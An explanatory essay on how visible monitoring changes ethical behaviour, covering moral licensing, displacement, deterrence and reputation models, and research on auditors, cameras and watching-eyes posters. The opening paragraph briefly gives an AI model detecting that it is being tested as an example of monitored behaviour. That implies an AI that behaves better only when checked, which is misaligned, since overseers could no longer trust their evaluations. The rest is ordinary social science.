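# Moral licensing and the "God is watching" effect: how visible monitoring changes ethical behaviour

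## The apples-and-cookies joke and four readings of it

Visible monitoring is any checking that the person or system being checked knows about or can infer. Examples include speed cameras, tax audits, restaurant inspections, and the tests developers run on an AI model, if the model can detect that it is being tested. People often behave better under visible monitoring, and some psychologists have argued that the mere suggestion of a watcher is enough, such as a picture of eyes on a wall or a reminder that God sees everything. This improvement is informally called the "God is watching" effect.

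Checks rarely cover everything a person does. An employer who counts typing errors, for example, does not see who leaves early. Unchecked conduct might stay the same, improve along with the rest, or get worse. Displacement occurs when checking one kind of conduct increases misconduct where nobody checks. One much-discussed cause is moral licensing, in which a person behaves worse after a good act than they would have without it. The opposite pattern, in which a good act makes further good acts more likely, is called moral consistency.

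### The joke

Children are lining up for lunch at a Catholic school. At the head of the table is a pile of apples, with a note from a nun: "Take only one. God is watching." At the other end is a pile of chocolate chip cookies, with a note from a child: "Take all you want. God is watching the apples."

The joke is folklore of unknown origin. It was online by 14 November 2002, the date on Crosswalk's *Take only one, God is watching* (2002). Later copies tend to lead only to other copies; Everything Zoomer's *Today’s Joke* (2013), for example, credits another joke site. The details vary between versions, but the child's reasoning hardly changes. A teacher writes the first note in the version that luvmydog2 (2005) posted on a health forum, while a cook writes it in The Lutheran Witness' *Shedding Some Light*, which replaces the cookies with pumpkin squares. In China Daily's *God is watching the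 apples* (2010), "Little Johnny" writes the second note, and in Esparza's *Three classic Catholic jokes* (2018), one child whispers the line to another. The joke is a convenient illustration because it puts a monitored item and an unmonitored one on the same table, but it is not evidence about behaviour, since it involves no measurements.

Preachers who tell the apples-and-cookies joke treat it as being about God. Weliever (2016), in *God is Watching*, follows it with the proverb that the eyes of the Lord are in every place. Logos' sermon illustration *God is Watching* uses it to criticize the habit of imagining that God can watch only one thing at a time.

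That habit is common among adults. Barrett and Keil (1996), in *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, gave university students a questionnaire about God and a memory test on short stories in which God acts. On the questionnaire, 17 of 18 students agreed that God can do several mental activities at once. In one of the stories, God is answering a prayer elsewhere when a boy trapped in a river begins to pray, and God soon frees him. The test then asked whether the story had included God finishing the other prayer first, which it had not. Students wrongly answered yes to 61% of such items, which gave God a human limit that the stories never mentioned, but they got only about 14% of the plain facts wrong. A separate group of students heard nearly the same stories with God replaced by an invented computer whose sensors covered the whole earth. They made the same sort of mistake somewhat less often,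 so part of the result probably comes from how people follow a story about any agent. Still, when the first group were not being careful, they thought about God much as the child does.

### Two questions about the trays

The joke combines two questions. One is why the nun's note keeps children from taking a second apple. The note contains a rule and a claim about a watcher, and either could deter them. Some children may not have known there was a limit. Others may consider the detection probability, their estimate of the chance that someone will notice the extra apple and trace it to them. They may also have a reputation motive (the wish to be thought well of by others) or a self-image motive (the wish to think well of oneself, which can operate with no audience). If a child believes the note, it invokes supernatural monitoring, the belief that a god or spirit sees and judges what one does.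 Otherwise, it is at most a surveillance cue, something that suggests a watcher when nobody may be watching.

The other question is how the nun's note affects the number of cookies the children take. Answering it requires a comparison with the same lunch without any notes, which the joke leaves out. Children like cookies and would take plenty at that lunch too. If they take four each with or without a note on the apples, the note has not changed how many cookies they take, and a visitor who saw one apple and four cookies on every plate would be wrong to blame the monitoring.

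(There is a further wrinkle, which is that the cookies carry no rule. Taking four may be greedy, but it breaks no instruction. A rise in cookie-taking is displacement in the strict sense only if the children understand that they should leave some for the rest of the line.)

### Four readings of the cookies

The least interesting possibility is that the note affects only how children behave at the apples. They take fewer apples, but as many cookies as they would have without the note.

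On the inference reading, the note on the apples suggests that nobody is watching the cookies, because a nun who cared about the cookies would have put a note there too. Any child who can read could draw that conclusion, including one who dislikes apples and never touched the first tray.

Substitution can happen without a watcher or a conscience. A child who wants two things to eat but is allowed only one apple will also take a cookie, and would do the same if the apples ran out.

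On the licensing reading, the child who passed up a second apple feels good about it and so feels entitled to cookies. *How to Measure Behavioral Spillovers* (Galizzi and Whitmarsh, 2019) reviews research on how a change in one behaviour affects a different, later one. It gives the similar example of a runner who thinks, "I ran an hour, I deserve a big slice of cake," and calls this pattern "permitting".

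| Reading | Cookies taken, compared with a lunch without notes | Who takes more | What should remove the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spread | The same | Nobody | There is no rise to remove |
| Inference | More | Everyone who reads the apple note | A note on the cookies too |
| Substitution | More, and more still as the apple limit tightens | Children who wanted extra apples | A looser apple limit |
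| Licensing | More | Only children who held back to a single apple | Handing out the apples, so that nobody can take credit for restraint |

The child states the inference reading almost word for word, telling people to help themselves because the watcher is looking elsewhere. Nothing in the text supports a licensing reading, although it is easy to see one because a small act of virtue comes before an indulgence in the line. A child arguing from licence would have written something like "You only had one apple, so you've earned these", and the joke never mentions whether the child took an apple.

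The readings can be true together, since a child can be both hungry and shrewd. Which of them holds may also depend on what is on the unchecked tray. *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, for example, describes a field experiment in which students who were checked for mistakes became less punctual but stole no more than before. The note on the apples could also save some cookies, if one act of restraint leads to another or if the children share Weliever's view of how much God can see.

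### A real table with two bowls

*Effects of Deindividuation Variables on Stealing Among Halloween Trick-or-Treaters* (Diener, Beaman and colleagues, 1976) describes an experiment close to the joke. The researchers put a bowl of candy bars and a bowl of pennies and nickels about two feet apart in the entrance halls of homes in Seattle. A woman told each arriving child to take one candy, gave no rule for the money and left the room. A hidden observer watched through a peephole in a decorative backdrop. Of 1,352 children, 416 took extra candy, money or both.

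Children were much less likely to take something they should not have when the woman could identify them. Among children who came alone, 7.5% of those who had given their names and addresses did so, compared with 21.4% of those who were anonymous. In groups, the figures were 20.8% and 57.2%. These results bear on why the apples are safe, but they reveal little about the cookies, because every child heard the same candy rule and there was no comparison group that faced the money bowl without it.

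The study does show a problem with testing for licensing, though. Its percentages imply that about 58 children took money but no extra candy, roughly 6% of those who kept to the candy rule. Of the 358 or so who broke that rule, about 86 (24%) also took money. Differences between the children could explain this gap without any reverse licensing, in which behaving well once leads to behaving well again. Some children are bolder than others, and some were less likely to be caught that night, so they would be likelier to take both candy and money whatever effect the candy rule had on them. A cafeteria study that compared children who took one apple with children who took three would have the same problem. It would be comparing two kinds of children, and the difference between them could hide a real licensing effect.

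### A two-tray experiment

Randomly choosing which children see the note avoids this problem. Galizzi and Whitmarsh recommend randomly assigning people to an intervention on the first behaviour or to none, then comparing the second behaviour between the two groups. Here, the comparison is the average number of cookies per child at lunches with an apple note minus the average at lunches without one.

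They also propose an elasticity, the percentage change in the second behaviour divided by the percentage change in the first. Suppose the note cuts apples from 2 to 1.2 per child, a fall of 40%, while cookies rise from 2 to 2.4, a rise of 20%. The elasticity is then −0.5, so each 1% drop in apples goes with a 0.5% rise in cookies.

The basic comparison is between lunches with no note and lunches with a note on the apples. If cookie-taking is the same at both, the note's effect did not spread. If it rises, something else is needed to say why, and a note on the cookies helps. This second note comes from the nun and reads only "God is watching". (A limit of one cookie would flatten everybody's behaviour and leave no room for a rise. The child's note has to stay out of the experiment altogether, because it would do the children's inferring for them.)

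The design also needs lunches with a note on the cookies alone, since that note may by itself put children off cookies. Comparing these with the lunches where both trays have notes shows whether adding the apple note raises cookie-taking even when the cookies have a note of their own. If inference was behind the rise, it should disappear, because children can no longer conclude that the cookies are unwatched. Much of it should remain if the cause was substitution or licensing.

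To distinguish substitution from licensing, the experimenters could have a cafeteria worker hand each child exactly one apple. Each child would be just as short of apples as under the one-apple limit but would have done nothing to be proud of, so children should still take the extra cookies if substitution is the cause, but not if licensing is. Relaxing the limit from one apple to two would be a less clean test. Substitution predicts that children would then take fewer cookies, but licensing might too, since obeying a looser limit takes less virtue.

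Another variation is to have children choose their apples either behind a screen or in front of a teacher and classmates, with the cookies behind a screen in both cases. If licensing works through reputation, children whose restraint was seen should take more cookies afterwards. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025), a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), starts from a similar prediction that licensing is larger when people are observed. If licensing works through self-image, the screen should make little difference, so a null result would count against only the reputation version. The comparison works best when the cookies have a note, because without one, a teacher standing by the apples is a further hint that nobody is guarding the cookies.

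Children copy each other, which could spoil the results. In the Halloween study, when the first child in an anonymous group broke the rule, at least one other child followed in 83% of groups. Researchers should therefore randomise whole lunches instead of individual children, and they will need many lunches. They should also count the cookies discreetly, because a child who notices an adult with a clipboard will know the tray is being watched. Galizzi and Whitmarsh argue for experiments whose subjects do not know they are taking part, because observing people can change what they do.

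### How to read the numbers

If someone ran the lunches as an experiment, we would need a few statistical ideas to judge whether to believe the result. The same ideas apply to published research on watching eyes, religious reminders and licensing.

An effect size (*d*, or *g* when corrected for small samples) is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If the average rises from 2 cookies per child to 2.4 and the standard deviation is 2, *d* is 0.2. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Small effects take large samples to detect. Even when children are randomised individually, a study needs about 390 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.2, compared with about 64 for a *d* of 0.5.

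Publication bias is the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null ones, which inflates averages. With 50 children in each group, a difference is statistically significant by the usual test only if the measured *d* is about 0.4 or more. If journals published only significant results, a true effect of 0.2 would look at least twice its real size.

Preregistration means filing the hypothesis, sample size and analysis before collecting data. If a team measures ten unrelated outcomes and none has really changed, there is still a 40% chance that at least one will be statistically significant at the 5% level. Naming the main outcome beforehand makes it much harder to present that fluke as the result the team was looking for.

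A Bayes factor of 10 means the data are ten times as probable if the note changes cookie-taking as if it does not. A factor of 0.1 favours no effect just as strongly, and a factor of 1 favours neither. The Bayes factor matters most for the no-spread reading, which predicts a difference of zero. A non-significant result might mean that the note has no effect on cookie-taking or that the study was too small to tell. A Bayes factor helps to distinguish the two, because a study that is too small will usually give a value not far from 1.

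## Why people behave better when someone is watching

The nun's note could work because children fear getting caught, care about their reputation, or want to think well of themselves. The theories behind these three motives differ on when a watcher should matter. For example, a child who fears only punishment has no reason to behave better in front of a watcher who never tells anyone.

### The fear of getting caught

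Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated crime as a choice like any other. People break the law if they expect to get more out of it than out of the next best use of their time. The simplest version of the rule ignores other uses of time and assumes that people care only about average outcomes. A person then offends when

*b* > *p* × *f*

where *b* is the gain from the offence, *p* is the detection probability and *f* is the penalty, measured in the same units as the gain.

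Suppose a second apple is worth 1 to a child and the penalty for getting caught taking it is 4. If the child thinks the chance of getting caught is 0.05, the expected penalty is 0.2 and the child takes the apple. At 0.5, the expected penalty is 2 and the child leaves it. The child's choice changes at 0.25, where the expected penalty equals the value of the apple. A watcher who raises the child's estimate from 0.05 to 0.2 makes no difference to this child. The same watcher would stop a child who faces the same penalty but values the apple at between 0.2 and 0.8.

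Becker defined the probability of conviction, *p*, as the share of offences that end in conviction, but only a person's own estimate of *p* can affect their decision. A note saying that someone is watching can therefore deter people even when nobody is, and a hidden camera deters no one until people hear about it.

A 5% chance of losing 40 and a 50% chance of losing 4 carry the same average loss. Becker showed that if offenders care only about this average, the cheapest policy is to catch very few people and punish them enormously, because catching people is expensive and raising a fine costs very little. People with experience of the courts tend to believe the opposite, and Becker quotes a British lord's view that "Certainty of detection is far more important than severity of punishment." Becker's explanation was that offenders like risk. A child who enjoys a gamble would rather face the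 5% chance of losing 40, so frequent checks with a mild penalty deter that child more. Early estimates from US state data on seven felonies fitted this explanation, since the probability of punishment usually had a larger effect than its severity. But the pattern would be much the same if people had no taste for risk and treated a 5% chance as zero.

A bigger difficulty is that people are more honest than the rule predicts. In the Halloween experiment, the children who came alone and anonymously had little reason to fear getting caught, yet nearly four in five took nothing they should not have. Becker's framework can accommodate them, because he counted "psychic" income as part of the gain and let people differ in their willingness to break the law. But this treats conscience as a number that varies from person to person, and the rule cannot predict whether a watcher will change it.

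### What other people will think

Someone with no power to punish can still form a low opinion. Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, published a model of this in 2006. In the model, people do good deeds for a mixture of reasons: they care about the cause, they get something material out of it, and they want a good reputation. Observers see only the deed and have to guess at the mixture. Leaving out material rewards, a simplified version has a person do the good deed when

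*v* + *x* × *m* × *G* > *c*

Here *v* is how much the person values the deed for its own sake, *c* is what they give up to do it, and *m* is how much they care about their reputation. Visibility, *x*, covers the chance that someone sees the deed, how many people hear about it and how long they can look it up, so it can be greater than 1. *G* is the difference between what observers think of people who do the deed and what they think of people who do not.

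Visibility improves behaviour because it multiplies the reward for looking good. That reward depends on how much better observers think of people who do a good deed than of people who don't. Observers judge this difference by who does the deed, and visibility changes who does it, so the reward itself can change.

Suppose the good deed is leaving the second apple for someone further back in the line, and every child who does so loses 0.8. How much the children care about the others in line, *v*, is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Half the children care about their reputation (*m* = 1) and half do not (*m* = 0). With no visibility, only children with *v* above 0.8 leave the apple. As visibility rises, children with lower *v* who care about their reputation start to leave it too.

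| Visibility (*x*) | Children who hold back | Average *v* of those who hold back | Average *v* of the rest | Gap (*G*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.96 | 40% | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 1.88 | 50% | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| 4.8 | 60% | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.17 |

More children behave well as visibility increases, but each further gain requires a larger increase. About the first unit of visibility adds 20 percentage points, while going from 50% to 60% takes almost three units. Beyond 60%, more visibility has no effect, because the only children still taking a second apple do not mind who sees them.

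As visibility rises, good behaviour also becomes a worse guide to character. With no visibility, only children who care a lot about the others hold back. At a visibility of 4.8, the children who hold back are only slightly more considerate on average than those who do not. A nun would therefore learn little about which children to trust with an unguarded tray by watching them while it is guarded.

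This depends on the children differing in how much they care about reputation. If all of them had *m* = 1, the gap would stay at 0.5 as visibility rose, until every child was holding back. The new recruits would lower the average of the group they joined, but they would lower the average of the group they left by just as much. Bénabou and Tirole make the general point that differences in concern for image are a source of noise, which visibility amplifies. Good deeds done in public then come under suspicion. (Payment for good deeds can cause similar suspicion, which is one route to crowding out, the weakening of a person's own reasons to behave well by outside control or reward.)

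Donors seem to care about having an audience. Anonymous gifts are typically less than 1% of all donations, although they bring the same tax deduction as other gifts and people admire them most. Bénabou and Tirole also cite a study by Patricia Funk of postal voting in Switzerland. Voting by post was easier than going to the polls, which should have raised turnout, but neighbours could no longer see who had voted. Overall turnout did not rise, and in small communes it fell. Because the reform changed convenience and visibility together, the study cannot fully separate their effects, but greater convenience alone should not have reduced turnout.

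The model also explains why the same watcher can work through shame in one place and pride in another, depending on what most people do. A child who takes two apples looks greedy if almost everyone else takes one. If almost everyone takes two, doing the same doesn't look bad, but a child who takes only one earns some credit.

However, the reputation motive pushes people towards whatever their audience admires, which may not be good behaviour. The nun would think well of a child who took one apple, but other ten-year-olds might be more impressed by a child who got away with taking five.

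### What people think of themselves

Bénabou and Tirole's equation can also apply when nobody else is watching. People remember what they did better than why they did it, so they later judge their own character partly by their record. In this case, visibility stands for the chance that a person will remember the act but not the reasons for it. A child alone with the apples still has a reason to behave well, because a month later the child may judge their own character by what they did. Bénabou and Tirole trace this idea to Adam Smith, who wrote in 1759 that we judge our own conduct as an "impartial spectator" would.

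In an experiment by Jason Dana and colleagues, people could choose not to find out how their decisions affected others. Many who would otherwise have been generous chose not to know, and then made the selfish choice. This suggests that they cared about feeling generous, because people who cared only about the others would have wanted the information.

In *The Dishonesty of Honest People* (2008), Mazar, Amir and Ariely proposed a related theory called self-concept maintenance, which holds that people cheat for gain, but only as far as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. It predicts a lot of small cheating and little large cheating, even when nobody could find out. It also suggests that reminding people of their own standards should reduce cheating, and a watcher might remind them without threatening anyone.

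Their best-known experiment tested whether a moral reminder affects cheating. The 229 participants first wrote down either as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember or ten books they had read in high school. They then had four minutes to search grids of numbers for pairs that added up to exactly 10. Two participants, drawn at random, would get $10 for each grid they reported solving. Half the participants handed in their work. The others tore out the page and kept it, so nobody could check their reports.

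People who had listed books reported solving 4.22 grids on average when nobody could check, compared with 3.06 when the experimenters could. People who had listed commandments reported 2.77 when nobody could check and 3.12 when the experimenters could. Among those who could cheat, people who had listed books reported 1.45 more grids than people who had listed commandments (*d* = 0.48). Listing commandments seemed to have eliminated cheating.

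The finding that listing commandments reduces cheating did not replicate. In *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories, using a preregistered protocol that the original researchers had helped to develop. The main analysis covered 4,674 participants from the 19 laboratories that met the inclusion criteria or had an exception approved before anyone saw the data. Among people who could cheat, those who had listed commandments reported solving 0.11 more grids on average than those who had listed books. The effect size (*d*) was −0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.04, so any benefit of the reminder is probably tiny. The results varied between laboratories no more than expected by chance, and the reminder did not work detectably better where participants were more religious.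 FORRT's online atlas of replications lists no other replication of the study in its entry *The Dishonesty of Honest People*.

The replication is weaker evidence against the broader theory because there was little cheating for a reminder to prevent. Among participants who had listed books, those who could cheat reported only 0.15 more grids than those who could not, compared with 1.16 more in the original study, and the replication's confidence interval included zero. Verschuere and colleagues also compared the uncheckable reports with the number of grids the checked group had correctly marked, as the original study had done. This raised the difference to 0.56, but some of that could come from honest students who solved a grid and forgot to circle the numbers. The same measure gave a difference of 0.83 among people who had listed commandments, so the reminder still did not help.

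People still claimed much less money than they could have. A student who had torn out the page could have claimed all 20 grids, yet the average claim was about 3.5. Self-image could explain this, but so could caution, since a student who claims to have solved 20 grids in four minutes risks being suspected of cheating.

Averages can also make a few large lies look like many small ones. In a study that Verschuere and colleagues cite, people rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting higher numbers. The average report was 3.63, a little above the 3.5 that honest reports should give. That average could mean that many people inflated their reports slightly, as self-concept maintenance predicts, or that 5% of people always reported a six and everyone else told the truth.

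### Experiments with an audience

The broadest evidence on being watched comes from studies of prosocial behaviour, such as giving to charity, sharing money or contributing to a common fund. *Does observability affect prosociality?* (Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson, 2018) pooled 134 effects from 117 papers, with 788,164 participants. Each study compared a control group with people whose identity or behaviour was, or seemed, more observable.

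On average, being observed made people more generous. The correlation between observation and prosocial behaviour was 0.141, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This is a fairly small effect, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.28.

The effect of being watched varies widely between studies. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread that Bradley and colleagues estimated, 95% of them lie between about −0.2 and 0.45, so an audience probably makes people less generous in some settings. Bradley and colleagues cite field experiments in Morocco in which observation reduced charitable giving.

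They went on to ask which features of a study went with larger effects. These four made a statistically significant difference when tested one at a time:

| Larger effect | Correlation (number of effects) | Smaller effect | Correlation (number of effects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The choice could affect how others treated the person later in the study | 0.248 (24) | It could not | 0.119 (110) |
| Repeated choices | 0.269 (25) | A single choice | 0.106 (94) |
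| Group dilemmas, such as paying into a shared fund | 0.251 (26) | Bargaining games, usually between two people | 0.119 (74) |
| Laboratory | 0.170 (99) | Field or online | 0.077 (35) |

The first row is the most relevant to people's motives. In studies with consequences, a stingy player might meet the same people, or people who knew the player's record, in a later game. Being watched had about twice the effect in these studies, as we would expect if people protect their reputations because reputations are useful. Becker's rule would also predict this, with worse treatment in the next game as the penalty. But being watched still had an effect when nothing in the study depended on the choice. Some people may value a good opinion for its own sake, while others may act out of habit as if they will meet the observer again.

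These features overlap, since repeated games give players more chances to reward and punish each other. When Bradley and colleagues analysed the significant features together, only repetition still predicted larger effects. A role for consequences is plausible and fits the theory, but the pooled data cannot separate consequences from the other features that tend to accompany them.

The largest correlation, 0.352, came from studies with passive observers, who neither played nor ran the experiment. For fellow players it was 0.154. This is surprising because reputation theories suggest that fellow players should matter most, since they can return a favour or punish a slight. In one of the passive-observer studies, the observers stood directly behind the participants as they made their choices, which would make almost anyone self-conscious. How closely someone watches may therefore matter as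 much as what they can do in response. Only 12 effects involved passive observers, so the 0.352 figure is uncertain.

Studies in which people only felt watched, including those that used pictures of eyes, gave a correlation of 0.100. When observers could see both who the person was and what they did, the correlation was 0.172. The difference between types of observation was not statistically significant.

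Bradley and colleagues found no sign of publication bias, although the usual tests are unreliable when true effects vary as much as these. The field and online figure is probably the most useful number in the analysis for anyone designing checks. It is a correlation of 0.077, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.15, which is roughly half the overall average. However, it covers various, mostly voluntary good deeds, and a workplace rule enforced by a supervisor might produce quite different results.

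### Hospital corridors

Many hospitals send auditors onto the wards to count how often staff clean their hands, and the staff can usually see them coming. In *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, Srigley and colleagues (2014) studied two hospital units where an electronic system recorded every use of the soap and hand-rub dispensers. The system also tracked the auditors, so the researchers could compare dispenser use in front of an auditor with use elsewhere.

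Staff used each dispenser within sight of an auditor 3.75 times an hour, compared with 1.48 times an hour for dispensers out of the auditors' sight at the same time. The dispensers that the auditors could see had averaged 1.07 uses an hour the week before.

In the few minutes before an auditor arrived, the rate was only 1.50, and it jumped once the auditor was there. The visits were not randomly assigned, so auditors might have come at busy times, but a busy shift would not usually begin at the exact minute an auditor walked in. The researchers found no significant change inside patients' rooms, so the improvement seems to have been limited to roughly the areas the auditor could see.

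This effect is far larger than the average in Bradley and colleagues' analysis, and all three theories help to explain why. The rule was clear, the staff were identifiable, the auditor was writing things down, and cleaning one's hands takes a few seconds. The hospital's official figures therefore described how staff behaved in front of auditors. Dispenser counts do not measure whether staff cleaned their hands at the right moments, but a compliance rate recorded by visible auditors could greatly overstate compliance during the rest of the day.

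### The Hawthorne effect

Researchers often call this kind of change the Hawthorne effect, meaning that people behave differently because they know someone is studying them. The name comes from the Hawthorne Works, a Western Electric factory near Chicago where researchers ran experiments between 1924 and 1932. In the textbook story, output rose when the researchers brightened the lights and rose again when they dimmed them, because the workers were responding to the attention.

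Levitt and List (2011), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, tracked down the records of the Hawthorne lighting experiments, which many people had assumed were lost. They found at most weak signs that workers were responding to the experiment itself. The experimenters had changed the lights on Sundays, when the factory was closed. Output rose on the Monday after a change, but it also rose on Mondays when nobody had touched the lights.

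In another well-known Hawthorne experiment, researchers moved five women who assembled telephone relays to a separate room, where their output climbed over several years. But the researchers also changed the women's rest breaks, hours and pay scheme, replaced two of the five partway through, and had no proper comparison group. The women may have worked harder because someone was watching, but better breaks, pay tied more closely to their own output or faster colleagues could each explain much of the rise.

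The Hawthorne effect is real in some settings, such as hospital corridors, but the studies at the Hawthorne factory are poor evidence for it. The term also covers several changes that can occur when researchers arrive, including feedback, novelty and friendlier supervisors. Visible monitoring is narrower, and researchers can test its effect by changing only whether people know that someone is checking.

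### Cameras in public and on police officers

Security cameras roughly fit Becker's rule, since they work, if at all, mostly by making offenders think they are more likely to get caught. In *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention*, Piza and colleagues (2019) reviewed 40 years of evaluations and found that crime fell by about 13% in areas with cameras relative to comparison areas. The largest and most consistent reductions were in car parks. Schemes where staff actively watched the screens did better than those that only recorded, and they found no significant effect on violent crime.

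Cameras appear to deter car theft more than violence, possibly because a car thief has time to look for a camera and leave, while someone throwing a punch outside a bar may not be considering the chance of getting caught at all. However, most of the evaluations compared places that had not been randomly assigned to get cameras. Many schemes also added other measures, such as better lighting, and these schemes tended to show larger effects, so the cameras may not account for all of the reduction in crime.

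Police body cameras have had a much better test. In Washington DC, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock randomly decided which of 2,224 officers would wear cameras, then followed them for at least seven months. *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (2019) compared the two groups on use of force, civilian complaints and other outcomes, such as what happened to their cases in court. The differences were very small, and none was statistically significant.

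One possible reason Washington's police cameras showed little measurable effect is that officers without cameras often worked alongside officers who had them. If the cameras improved everyone's conduct, comparing the two groups would hide some of the benefit. Supervisors also already reviewed uses of force, and bystanders filmed on their phones, so a camera may have done little to raise the chance of misconduct being detected. Officers may also have reasoned that nobody would look at most of the footage. And in a violent encounter, an officer may have little time to think about who is watching.

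## Whether pictures of eyes make people behave better

Since the mid-2000s, some researchers have argued that a photograph of a pair of eyes makes people more generous and more honest, even when they know that nobody is there. Unlike an auditor checking whether nurses on a hospital ward clean their hands, a photograph can't see or record what people do. This "watching-eyes effect" is the best-known claim about surveillance cues, and public bodies have acted on it. Van Lange and Manesi (2023), in *Reputation Reminders*, mention eye pictures in public spaces in Britain, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, some of them meant to discourage bicycle theft and littering.

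### How a picture could have an effect

The proposed explanation is that pictures of eyes mistakenly set off people's reaction to being watched. People notice eyes that look straight at them, and babies only a few days old already look longer at a direct gaze. A direct gaze also makes people think about their reputation, perhaps without realising it, because someone who is looking at them can form an opinion of them. Van Lange and Manesi argue that this reaction made sense in the small groups in which humans evolved, where anything that looked like a pair of watching eyes usually was one.

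The reaction would have to be quick and automatic, since anyone who stops to think knows that a poster cannot see. Fox (2018), in *Does Technological Surveillance Change Behavior?*, reviewed research suggesting that people begin to form an impression of the intention behind a gaze within 150 to 170 milliseconds, before they work out where the eyes are pointing. But research on how quickly people react to a gaze cannot establish that pictures of eyes make them put money in a box.

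Under Becker's rule, a picture of eyes should not affect people who know that it doesn't change their chance of getting caught. If such pictures do make people behave better, part of the effect of a real watcher probably comes from habit.

### Eyespots and an honesty box

In *Nobody's watching?* (2005), Haley and Fessler tested the idea with the dictator game. One player, the dictator, receives some money and decides how much of it, if any, to give to a second player, who must accept the decision. If the players are anonymous and play only once, a dictator who cares only about money should keep it all.

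Haley and Fessler ran five versions of the game, with 124 people in total. Some participants used a computer that displayed stylised eyespots, and some wore earmuffs that deadened the sound of other people. Almost twice as many participants gave money when the screen had eyespots as in the control games, although choices were equally anonymous in both. The earmuffs, which should have made people feel more alone, appeared to reduce giving, but the difference was not statistically significant.

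Bateson, Nettle and Roberts (2006), in *Cues of being watched enhance cooperation in a real-world setting*, reported a test in a coffee room at the University of Newcastle. The 48 members of the psychology division could pay for their drinks through an honesty box, at 30p for tea, 50p for coffee and 10p for milk. A notice at eye height listed the prices. Each week for ten weeks, the researchers changed the picture at the top of the notice, alternating between eyes and flowers. They counted the money in the box and roughly estimated how much people were drinking from the amount of milk used.

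People paid an average of 41.7p per litre of milk in the weeks with a picture of eyes and 15.1p in the weeks with a picture of flowers, a ratio of 2.76. Payments per litre rose every time the picture changed from flowers to eyes and fell every time it changed back.

The ratio is more impressive than the amounts, which differed by about 27p per litre of milk, less than the price of one tea. A litre is enough for perhaps 20 cups, which at 30p each should have brought in £6. On this rough estimate, people paid about 7% of what they owed in the weeks with eyes and 2.5% in the weeks with flowers. A few people who paid only in the eye weeks could have produced most of the rise. Bateson and colleagues had only weekly totals, so they could not tell how many people had changed their behaviour, and the comparison covered only ten weeks in one room.

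The eyes might also have worked by drawing attention to the price list. Bateson and colleagues thought this unlikely, because everyone already knew the rule and nobody making a drink could miss the notice. A later café experiment supports their view. The odds of littering were about half as high with posters of eyes as with posters of flowers, whether the poster asked customers to clear their litter or carried an unrelated message.

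People are often generous in anonymous experiments, and some scholars had taken this as evidence that humans care about strangers for their own sake. Bateson and colleagues argued that concern for reputation might explain this generosity instead. If a photocopied pair of eyes can affect behaviour, participants in anonymous experiments might also be responding to stray cues of being watched.

### Repeating the dictator game

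Nettle, Harper and colleagues (2013), in *The watching eyes effect in the Dictator Game*, pointed out that Haley and Fessler had found two separate effects. With eyespots, the average gift was larger, and more people gave something. When Nettle and colleagues ran the game again, only the second effect appeared. Each of their 118 students sat behind a curtain with £5 to divide between themselves and a randomly chosen student. Posters on the walls asked them not to eat or drink and showed either a pair of eyes or the university's logo. With eyes, 80% gave something, compared with 63% with the logo. The average gift was about the same, partly because fewer people made large gifts. Only 9% gave away more than half the money with eyes, compared with 22% with the logo, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

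Nettle and colleagues then pooled all seven dictator-game studies they could find, with 887 participants. Pictures of eyes multiplied the odds of giving something by 1.39, so if 60% of people give something without them, about 68% would with them. The average gift did not reliably rise. Nettle and colleagues suggested that eyes might make behaviour less varied rather than more generous. This could still be a reputation effect, since keeping everything looks mean and giving nearly everything away may look odd.

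Laboratory games have produced inconsistent results, even for the same researcher. In three experiments for Sparks's master's thesis at McMaster University, people who saw eyes were no more generous than people who saw landscapes, and in one they were significantly less generous. In 2013, Sparks and Pat Barclay published an experiment in which eyes did increase giving, but only if people saw them briefly. *No effect of ‘watching eyes’*, by Rotella, Sparks and colleagues, reports a preregistered study that followed that method with 355 Canadian students, who each had $10 to divide. The study had a 95% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one from 2013, but the eyes made no significant difference.

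This null result is weak evidence against an effect of pictures, because even real observation had no detectable effect in the same experiment. A third group of students knew that the others in their session would see their decisions on a whiteboard. They felt more watched but did not give significantly more. The median gift was $5, an even split, so there was little room for anyone to become more generous.

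However, the study counts against the proposed explanation. Students who had seen the eyes did not report feeling more watched than students with a blank screen. Eyes also made no significant difference to how anonymous people felt in Nettle and colleagues' experiment. Defenders of the effect can reply that the feeling is unconscious, or that it had worn off before the questionnaire, but both replies make the explanation harder to test.

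### Pooling the experiments

The main challenge to the effect came from two meta-analyses by Stefanie Northover and three colleagues, published online in 2016 and in print in 2017. Northover described them in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Both covered generosity, mostly in dictator games and requests for charitable donations. The first analysed how much people gave, in 26 experiments with 2,732 participants, and the second whether they gave anything at all, in 27 experiments with 19,512. The average effect sizes were 0.03 and 0.13 respectively (Fradera, 2016, *Two meta-analyses find no evidence that “Big Brother” eyes boost generosity*), and neither was significantly different from zero.

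The first result makes it unlikely that eyes lead people to give more money in such experiments. The second is weaker evidence against Nettle and colleagues' suggestion that eyes increase the number of givers. An effect of 0.13 would normally be easy to distinguish from zero with nearly 20,000 people. Here it was not, which suggests that results varied between experiments by more than chance, so eyes may have had an effect in some of them and none in others.

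Researchers had already proposed many conditions that might explain such disagreement, and Northover listed several. In one study, eyes affected men but not women. In others, they affected only people who were not angry, or only how people treated members of their own group. Some researchers found an effect when few people were around, and others when many were. Each condition came from one or a few studies, and researchers who check many subgroups will find some effects by chance, so this list is weak evidence that the conditions matter.

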